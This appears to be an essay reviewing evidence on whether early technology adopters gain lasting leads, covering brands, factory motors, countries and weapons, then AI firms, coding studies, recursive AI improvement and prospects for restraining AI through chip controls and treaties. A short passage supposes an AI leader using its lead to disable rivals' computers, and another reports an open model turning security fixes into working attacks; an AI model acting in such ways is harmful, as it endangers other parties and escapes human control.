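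Many firms remembered as pioneers were not first. Xerox began selling copiers in 1959, nine years after 3M. Chux sold disposable nappies from 1950, and Pampers followed in 1961. Gillette's safety razor came out 27 years after the Star. In an often-quoted *Advertising Age* list, 19 of the 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983. People took this as evidence for moving first, but the list included Gillette, as well as Kodak, which entered the camera business almost fifty years after the first cameras went on sale. The list shows that a firm can keep a lead for decades, but most of these firms did not get theirs by being first.

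The comparison favors early leaders, because Golder and Tellis chose them for their success but chose pioneers only for being first. Pampers succeeded as a late entrant, but other late entrants failed and so were not counted as early leaders. It would be fairer to compare pioneers with the average follower, which the study lets us do roughly. It covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category. Ten brands that divide a whole market have an average share of 10%, the same as the pioneers. The true average is probably a little lower, because old records are likely to miss some small brands. By this estimate, pioneers did about as well as other entrants or slightly better, but they were far from dominating their markets.

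The study also measured market share, not profit. As Golder and Tellis acknowledge, a pioneer has no competitors at first and may earn enough in those years to justify the investment, even if its brand later disappears. Among products introduced after the Second World War, pioneers typically led for about five years, often while sales were still small.

Later research looked at why the results vary so much between products. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 categories, found that pioneers did better where customers wanted variety and worse where customers cared more about quality. Pioneers also did badly where later entrants could use much better technology. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how a follower can overtake a pioneer by improving the product or finding a better way to sell it. For example, Maxim was the first freeze-dried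 coffee, but Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook it with a better position in the market.

### Why factories waited for electric motors

Factories that bought electric motors are a closer match for the early-adopter claim than firms that sold nappies. American factories first used electricity to drive machines in the 1880s. In 1899, motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to reach half (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*).

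*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how early adopters used electric motors in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

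Electricity helped some firms much more than others. By 1891 it was usually cheaper than steam for a small workshop, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Printers and clothing makers also valued electric motors because they were clean and ran at a steady speed. But large factories could still run their machines more cheaply with steam.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Few owners would scrap a working factory to do this. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, identify these older plants as a main cause of the delay in productivity gains, together with the price of power, which fell substantially only after about 1914. For three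 decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital. From 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industries.

David and Wright credit the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work when electric motors were making it easier.

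A company that built its first electric factory in 1925 got a much better system than one that had fitted a motor to its old shafts in 1895. By then, the early company might have had more experienced engineers, but also an old building it was reluctant to abandon. Devine found that some plants still used motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s. These histories rely on engineers' accounts and industry totals, so they cannot establish whether early adopters ended up more profitable than late ones. They do show that for about thirty years, most factories lost little by waiting.

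### When technologies reached each country

Countries seem at first to fit the early-adopter claim better. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and electricity, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in when countries adopted technologies accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

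That is a large effect, but it comes from an economic model, not an experiment. The model calculates how much poorer a country would be if it used older technology and everything else stayed the same. But wars, bad government and poor schools can both keep a country poor and delay new technology, so ending the delay might not bring the whole gain. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) also found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in delays, while differences between countries explained 18%.

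*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Suppose we plot the number of telephone lines in two countries over time, relative to the size of their economies. If the second country's curve has the same shape as the first's but starts 20 years later, telephones arrived there 20 years later. If its curve is still lower after we allow for the delay, the second country uses telephones less intensively. Comin and Mestieri made this comparison for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

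They found that adoption delays have shrunk, most of all in poor countries. The mechanised spinning spindle, invented in 1779, took 130 years on average to reach a country, according to figures that Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) takes from the paper. Newer inventions have spread much faster. But the gap in how intensively countries use technologies has widened. Averaged over all the technologies, non-Western countries used them about half as intensively as Western countries, which in the data include Japan.

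In 1820 average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how long countries took to adopt technologies and how intensively they used them together reproduce about 75% of this increase. Delays in adoption mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, but the further divergence in the twentieth came from differences in intensity of use.

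The countries that gained most were those where a technology spread through much of the economy, and a country can be among the first to have a technology without managing that. A country with few telephones could reasonably be called late, since richer countries reached a higher level of use long ago, but then the early-adopter claim is about when a technology becomes widely used, not when it first arrives. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why some countries used technologies so much more. Some of the causes, such as good roads and easy credit, may have made those countries richer in other ways too.

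### Countries that caught up

Economists have long argued that coming late can be an advantage. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron observed that a latecomer can borrow the newest machinery without repeating the mistakes that led to it. He thought that the further behind a country was, the faster it could grow once it began to industrialize. Latecomers also had to find substitutes for what Britain had built up slowly. German industry raised much of its capital from large banks, and in Russia, where banks were weak, the state raised it through taxes.

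Electricity gives his argument some support. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and David and Wright report that by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones did. By 1930, Japan had shifted to electric power more completely than the United States. Many small Japanese workshops had never been able to afford steam engines, so they had no old system to replace and went straight from hand work to small electric motors.

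But Britain gained less from electricity than Japan or the United States. Productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with 4.3% in Japan and over 5% in the United States during the 1920s. Britain had caught up in its use of motors, but David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of reorganising work around high wages, and more workers with a secondary education.

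Gerschenkron wrote mainly about European countries that did industrialise. Many others stayed poor, and the widening income gap since 1820 shows that coming late has not been an advantage on average. Comin and Hobijn found that rapid growth in Japan, and later in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, coincided with a sharp fall in how long these places took to adopt new technology. Their late start was therefore very different from putting off adoption indefinitely.

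The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a similar conclusion about the strongest countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that one power overtakes another more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy than by dominating the most important new industry and collecting the profits. The second explanation is the more familiar one.

Before the First World War, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America's success in spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. As Heilbroner noted, interchangeable parts had appeared earlier in France and England. Ding thinks the United States trained a much broader pool of ordinary mechanical engineers, even though the best German scientists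 were probably ahead. He makes a similar argument about the late twentieth century, when Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics but American firms used computers in more parts of the economy.

Ding examined only three industrial revolutions, and the countries differed in many other ways. The United States had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan's growth slowed after a financial crash. Still, Germany and Japan do not fit the early-adopter claim well, because each led a very promising new industry without overtaking the United States.

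### Military inventions

A lead should matter most in war, where a defeated country may get no chance to catch up. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the adoption of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Rich countries can usually afford the innovation, but reorganisation is often harder for an established power because it threatens officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting.

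Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. The same year it put naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, which had other priorities, and the navy did not regain full control of them until just before the Second World War. Japan and the United States learned to send large numbers of aircraft from several carriers against a single target. By 1942 they were fighting the decisive carrier battles of the Pacific, and Britain had fallen behind in a kind of warfare it had invented. Similarly, Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany used them far more effectively in 1940.

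Some first users kept their lead. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. But Britain had more shipyards and spent more on its navy, and it still had the larger fleet in 1914. Its wealth and existing industry probably did more to preserve its lead than launching the first dreadnought did.

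### What a fair test would need

Wealth and skill can make early adoption look much more valuable than it is. Suppose half of 100 farms are well run and earn 12 a year, while the others earn 8. A new tool adds 1 to the income of any farm that uses it. If 40 of the well-run farms and 10 of the others adopt it early, the early adopters earn 12.2 on average and everyone else earns 8.8. The gap is 3.4, although the tool adds only 1. A researcher could find the tool's true effect by comparing farms that are equally well run, but good management is hard to measure.

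Comparisons between early and late adopters are most convincing when something other than ability decided who went first. Hybrid corn seems a useful but imperfect case. A farmer's chance to adopt depended partly on what breeders had produced for the area, but seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell most, which were often good farming areas anyway.

Napoleon's blockade of British trade provided a better test. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Réka Juhász studied its effect on French cotton spinning. The blockade kept British yarn out of some parts of France much more effectively than others, for reasons that had little to do with how good the local spinners were. The better-protected regions built more mechanised mills, and much of the industry was still there after peace returned. Thirty years later, firms in the regions with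 more spinning capacity were also more productive. This is some of the best evidence that an early start can bring a lasting gain. However, it applies to regions within one country, and they were early only compared with the rest of France, since Britain had mechanised decades before.

A fair test also has to count failed firms, as Golder and Tellis did, and failed technologies. Histories of adoption usually begin with something that worked, such as hybrid corn or electricity. They leave out people who paid early for a technology that failed, which makes early adoption look safer than it was. The test would also need to follow profits or incomes for many years, because someone who is ahead after one year may not be after ten. None of the studies of corn, consumer brands, motors or countries does all of this.

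### When it paid to move first

The claim that the first adopters gain a lead that others never close fits most of these cases poorly. The weaker claim that early adopters do somewhat better on average is more plausible, though the studies probably overstate the benefit because early adopters had other advantages.

Moving first helped most when rivals could not soon copy what the first mover had. Wallace's company could keep its parent lines secret, whereas a farmer's neighbours could see his field and buy the same seed. Moving first also helped when experience built up in one place, as it seems to have done in the French spinning regions. Early adoption was fairly safe when people could try the technology cheaply and it worked without many other changes. A farmer could plant a few rows of hybrid corn and go back to ordinary seed the next spring, and a small print shop could install a motor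 without rebuilding. In war, even a brief lead can be enough, as when Japan surrendered within the first month of the American nuclear monopoly.

Adopting later was an advantage when the technology was still improving quickly and early buyers had to commit to a poor version of it, as many factory owners did with motors. Later firms also benefited when a pioneer bore the cost of creating a market and they could enter it with a better product and more money to sell it. Countries gained from adopting later when they could build new factories without scrapping old ones.

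But followers did well only if they were ready to use a technology heavily once they adopted it. Japan had workshops that could use small motors and firms that could make them. Procter & Gamble, which sold Pampers, had the money to turn disposable diapers from a minor product into a mass-market one. Most countries that waited without the skills, roads and finance to use a technology widely stayed behind even after it reached them.

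## Are early adopters of AI gaining the most?

AI has spread quickly to most large firms, but there is little sign so far that using it has made them richer. There is better evidence about users than about AI developers or states, though much of it is self-reported.

### What firms report

Large firms are putting AI to work faster than they are profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who credited AI with any of their organisation's profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The share who credited it with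 at least 5% of that profit and called its effect significant was also unchanged, at about 6%.

Few respondents can know what their employer would have earned without AI, so these answers are rough. The share reporting gains could also stay flat while gains grow at firms that already had some. Nearly three-quarters of the top 6% said they had fundamentally redesigned how work is done, compared with a quarter of everyone else. McKinsey, which advises companies on such changes, treats this as a lesson for other firms. Redesigning work may help, but the top group had only 92 respondents, and well-run firms are probably better at both redesigning work and making money.

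*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives a gloomier picture. It surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI, with younger and more productive firms especially likely to. Yet nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

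Such forecasts have a poor record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

Comparing whole sectors avoids relying on executives' impressions of their own firms' productivity. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, by the American think tank EIG, compares each sector's productivity growth with the share of its companies using AI, which the Census Bureau measured in 2025. The results are mixed. Even a clear relationship would not have shown that AI raised productivity, since sectors differ in many other ways.

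### Programmers write more than they ship

Programmers began using AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Other developers from the same week would have been a less reliable comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

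Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more finished releases. New apps became more common in most of the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but people did not use new apps any more than before. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or customers had not yet found them.

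A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed one company that seemed an ideal place for AI to succeed. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to check) they completed. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The study found that it reached the target in the tenth month.

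The developers who adopted AI first were already far more productive than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. To avoid crediting AI with this difference, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. They estimate that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 46% above its earlier level by April 2026.

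The exact size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. He and colleagues' estimates of the average effect range from about 14% to 45%, depending on the method, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level. They think those two are too low because the methods used attribute much of the rise in early 2026 to the period itself rather than to AI.

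As its output grew, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, though this is a crude measure of quality. The gain in output was about 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12%, and possibly zero, in older ones. Factory owners had a similar experience when they fitted electric motors to old buildings.

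Starting early put a developer at this company ahead for a while. The estimated gain was about 50% after three months of use and 99% after nine. A colleague who started six months later would have been well behind at first, but had the same tools and could presumably learn to use them the same way.

### Whether users earn more

Denmark has the best data on pay, because researchers can link surveys of workers to official records of their earnings. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. It compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

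Two years later, the study found no difference and ruled out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who reported large gains in productivity. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found no effect among early adopters. Like the company study, this is evidence of cause and effect only if users and non-users would otherwise have followed similar paths.

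Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so employers might have kept the benefit. The study cannot test this because the firms' financial records stopped in 2022. It found no change in employment or total wages at workplaces that encouraged chatbots compared with those that didn't.

Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. There were too few of them to affect the average, and chatbots may not have caused their gains, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs. The earnings data also end in December 2024, before most workers had tried AI agents, so they provide little evidence about the tools of 2026.

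### The productivity J-curve

These weak results might mean that AI is less useful than people hoped, or that its benefits take time to appear. Economists who favour the second explanation often cite the productivity J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganise and later rises above its starting point.

Part of the dip can come from how productivity is measured. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce 1 unit, and it moves 10 of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so the firm looks 10% less productive, because the valuable system those 10 are building isn't counted as output. When they return to their old jobs, the new system lets all 100 workers produce 1.2 units each, or 120 in total. Output has grown 33% from its low point, but each worker is only 20% more productive than before the redesign. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*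 describes the same sequence in economic statistics, which first understate productivity growth and then overstate it.

The early loss can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers conducted before ChatGPT, when industrial AI mostly meant systems such as machine vision. In 2021, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants. The plants that used more AI also built up more unfinished stock, bought more robots and cut jobs.

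Older plants lost the most, and McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of their loss to dropping management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had faster growth in jobs, sales and output per worker than other firms. This comparison leaves out adopters that failed, as the early studies of market pioneers did.

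It is unclear how far AI caused these changes. Better firms might have adopted AI first, although a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. McElheran and colleagues also tried a second method, based on whether managers had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample where having such expertise determined whether they used AI. It also assumes that the expertise affected productivity only through the use of AI, which is hard to check. An earlier summary of the research claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the later version says that this method is not meant to give definitive causal estimates.

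People can easily claim that a disappointing technology is following a J-curve, with losses first and gains later, because a useless technology also starts with losses. Two or three years of poor results aren't enough to tell the two apart. According to Chicago Booth, steam took nearly 50 years to raise American productivity growth, so believers in AI could wait a long time before admitting they were wrong.

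Even a real J-curve does not imply that the first adopters gain the most. Suppose an early adopter loses 10 a year for two years while it reorganises, then gains 5 a year. After ten years it is 20 better off than if it had not adopted. A follower starts in the fourth year with a better product and a method that others have tested, so it loses only 5 that year and gains 5 in each of the next six. By the end of the same ten years it is 25 better off. The early adopter does better only if its experience gives it something the follower can't buy or copy.

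| Evidence on users | Type | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Self-reported | More large firms scale up agents, but the share reporting any profit from AI is flat |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Self-reported | Nine in ten executives see no effect on jobs or productivity so far |
| EIG | Correlational | Mixed link between a sector's AI use and its productivity growth |
| Demirer and colleagues | Causal if the matched developers are comparable | Commits up 180%, releases up 30% |
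| He and colleagues | Causal if output would otherwise have moved in parallel | Output per developer up by about 46%, with heavier review |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Causal on the same condition | No effect on pay or hours larger than 2% |
| McElheran and colleagues | Partly correlational, with attempts to identify a cause | Early losses, then faster growth among survivors |

### Whether the first developers stayed ahead

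The lead among companies that develop and sell AI has changed hands, though scarce talent, secrecy or customers who find it hard to switch might help a company keep an early lead. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI had the first great commercial success with it when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 then led Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Former OpenAI employees had founded Claude's developer, Anthropic, three years earlier. A Google model took first place in August 2024, and OpenAI regained it within weeks.

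Votes on a website measure which answers people like rather than what a model can do. Revenue is a useful second measure, and a follower gained ground there too. Anthropic said its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. OpenAI's was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and in July 2025 it had its first month with $1 billion in revenue, or $12 billion annualised. OpenAI went from earning more than five times as much as Anthropic to a little over twice as much.

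These figures are unaudited. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which can overstate the yearly revenue of a fast-growing company that may not keep its customers. Both companies were also spending more than they earned in 2025.

Customers can change supplier quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, programmers first used the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's Claude Code arrived around the time of the company's 2025 target and soon became dominant. The company had stopped using Cursor by February 2026. GitHub Copilot, which Demirer and colleagues call the first widely adopted AI coding assistant, went on sale in June 2022, but its early start did not keep later rivals out.

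However, the companies that overtook each other on Chatbot Arena all had billions of dollars to spend, or investors who did. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, guesses that building a new competitor to the leading American developers would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He expects this to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If these guesses are even roughly right, joining the leading group early may matter more than being the first in it.

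### Whether other countries will fall behind for good

Leicht is mainly concerned about countries that have no such developer. He argues that most of them will suffer the disruption AI causes without controlling the systems or receiving much of the profit. He thinks the gap will widen because American companies can use their best models to build the next ones, spend their revenue on more compute, and restrict what competitors can see or buy.

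He accepts that Europeans may become better off in absolute terms, with cheaper and better products, but he worries about their relative power. A country that depends on another for its most important technology may be unable to refuse demands for land, resources or military bases.

The argument against an early-adopter advantage is that followers have usually been able to buy or copy AI soon after it appears. A country can use a model without paying for the research behind it, and McKinsey notes that the price of a given amount of AI output has fallen, though firms' use has grown faster than the price has dropped. Competitors can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Distillation is one reason Leicht himself puts the followers' current lag at only about four months.

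Some evidence suggests that AI use is spreading between countries. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates from more than 30 million commits that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, which it describes as a modest and shrinking lead over other countries. Hospitals and factories may adopt AI more slowly, because programmers are among the easiest people to reach with a new online tool. If Ding is right that great powers gain most by spreading a technology through their economies, a country could do well with models bought from abroad.

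That depends on the seller continuing to sell, and distillation gets harder if developers keep their best models to themselves. Leicht therefore advises countries to build data centres for American companies in return for equal access to their models, and to protect industries that the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making machinery and South Korean memory chips. A follower is in a stronger position if it controls something scarce rather than only buying.

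Leicht also doubts that a few months' lead is worth much today. If an American firm discovers a new material a few months before a European firm does, and both need two years to bring a product to market, the lead hardly matters. It would matter more if factories became highly automated, or if the first firm could patent what its AI found.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best reason to expect AI to differ from hybrid corn or factory electricity is that AI could help researchers build better AI, whereas an electric motor did little to help engineers design the next one. AI can write software and suggest experiments, and AI research consists largely of both. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, a small lead could grow.

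The loop alone would not make followers take longer to catch up. If two developers improve along exactly the same path but one starts four months earlier, the second reaches every point four months after the first, however steep the path becomes. But the gap in ability at any moment depends on how fast they improve. A four-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.26 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

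A lead could then become permanent if the leader did something irreversible in those four months, such as disabling a rival's computers or buying up the supply of chips. It could also last if the leader progressed faster than its followers because it had more compute, or because they could no longer copy the leader. In a slower race, a four-month lead would give the leader much less time to act on a large advantage. The argument for a permanent lead therefore depends on both rapid acceleration and some way to keep others from catching up.

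Work that AI can't do may limit the acceleration. Demirer and colleagues estimate from their coding data that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage is 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a stage depends equally on AI's output, *x*, and human effort, which stays at 1. Its output is then (0.5*x*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3). Doubling *x* from 1 raises the stage's output by 21%, and even increasing *x* without limit raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays fixed.

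The equal weights are illustrative, and the estimate comes from ordinary software, not AI research. It also assumes people keep doing the remaining work. If AI doubled the human part as well, output in this example would double. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84% at He and colleagues' company, so a bottleneck that looks fixed can ease within a year or so. But AI researchers face other limits, including the compute they need for experiments.

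There is some direct evidence that the loop exists. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. This is a small example of AI improving the production of AI. Leicht thinks coding agents already make up much of the talent at leading developers, and that a new competitor without access to the best ones would be much slower. This is an informed outsider's opinion, not a measurement.

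The evidence against a strong loop is also indirect. He and colleagues cite a field study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. That study used tools from early 2025, and the later gains at He's company suggest that its result is a poor guide to newer tools. The gap between commits and releases is better evidence, because it persists with agents that work alone. Neither finding rules out faster progress inside a company that has better models than the ones it sells and thousands of chips to test the ideas those models generate.

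Outsiders could test part of the argument by tracking how long followers take to match each new leading model. Leicht estimates this lag at four months and expects it to grow, as it should if the loop already favours the leaders and they can prevent copying. A steady or shrinking lag would suggest that followers are still keeping up by imitation.

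## What makes AI easier or harder to hold back

If followers can match a leading model within months, a developer that stops on its own delays the technology by only those months. Whether a larger group could hold AI back for longer depends on the resources needed to build it and who has them. Training a leading system resembles enriching uranium in that it takes large, unusual facilities, while running a finished one takes little equipment and is easy to hide, like growing anthrax.

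### Scarce chips and large data centres

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of Mechanize) points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few factories make virtually all of the most advanced ones. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced of these machines. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a country that loses access to the supply can't quickly replace it.

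Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes inspection easier. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled chips leave no sales records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips or keep them at military sites closed to inspectors.

A treaty's success depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to train. If the world has 1 million chips and inspectors miss 1% of them, the 10,000 hidden chips are too few. If the world has 10 million and inspectors miss only 0.5%, the 50,000 hidden chips are more than enough. Barnett therefore thinks governments should track new chips as they leave the factory, which is much easier than finding them after a sale.

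Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its staff have done much of the detailed work on AI treaties. They have a reason to present a halt as practical, though they are frank about the difficulties.

### Few leaders, many copies

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that AI should be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted the bomb, and even North Korea built one, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race. Few people can advance the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI staff, puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

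The comparison leaves out how AI spreads once someone has built it. North Korea's bomb did not give anyone else a bomb, but if a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them.

The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of AI capability, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber skills, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

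Even eight months is a short time to prepare for a dangerous capability that nobody can withdraw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

But followers learn partly from the leaders' models, so the lag doesn't show how long they would take to catch up if the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, they think someone else might catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide.

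It is also very hard to be certain that a model's weights have been destroyed. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and can run on a few chips. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copy survived, and Peter Barnett calls this an unsolved problem. Restraint is therefore much easier before anyone trains such a model than afterwards.

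### Profits, armies and substitutes

Nobody could have kept most of the gains from geoengineering. AI Impacts expects AI developers to capture the value of their technology more easily, and noted in 2023 that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI. That expectation looks right for companies that sell AI, whose revenue has grown quickly, although most of their customers have made little profit from it so far.

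AI Impacts also doubts that a taboo among scientists would work as well as it did for geoengineering, because many people have already built careers in AI. It is more hopeful about review boards whose members would not profit from granting approval, like those that blocked covid challenge trials.

Military uses also make AI harder to hold back, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. A model that finds faults in a company's software can find them in an enemy's, so a state that gives up the military system may have to give up the civilian one too. By contrast, a government can run nuclear power stations without building bombs, and inspectors can check that it isn't building them.

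People disagree most about substitutes. The founders of Mechanize think that AI tools can't replace AI agents. Aguirre (2024) argued in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from specialised systems and from general ones no more capable than those of 2024. He has a point about many uses. A hospital that wants help reading scans, for example, doesn't need a machine that can do everything. But for an army or a software company whose rival has a stronger system, a weaker one is a poor substitute. The substitutes rule therefore predicts that limits on AI will be hard to keep unless all the main rivals accept them.

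| Feature | AI | An earlier case | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce equipment | Advanced chips from a few factories | Plants that enrich uranium | Helps |
| Visible sites | Large data centres for training, but not for running a model | Nuclear plants are visible, anthrax tanks are not | Helps before training |
| Number able to build it | A few developers, mostly in two countries | 31 countries could enrich uranium or extract plutonium | Helps |
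| Gains the developer can keep | Large | Very small for geoengineering | Hinders |
| Military use | The same systems | Separate uses for nuclear power and bombs | Hinders |
| Substitutes | Existing and specialised AI | Gas for nuclear power | Disputed |
| Resources needed | Falling quickly | American reactors became more expensive | Hinders |
| Copying | A file of about one terabyte | Encryption software | Hinders |

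The margin for error may also be smaller for AI. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, but AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint on AI would have to be more successful than restraint on nuclear power has been.

### How quickly AI needs less compute

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Nobody has found a similar minimum for AI, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations a chip performs.

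An often-quoted 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a roughly three- to fourfold fall each year. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability. It describes ability as *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is a model's training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the methods are. The paper estimates *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differed in size but not in method, and gets an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about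 6.

This result is very sensitive to *k*. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 per year, LLaMA 3.1 gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

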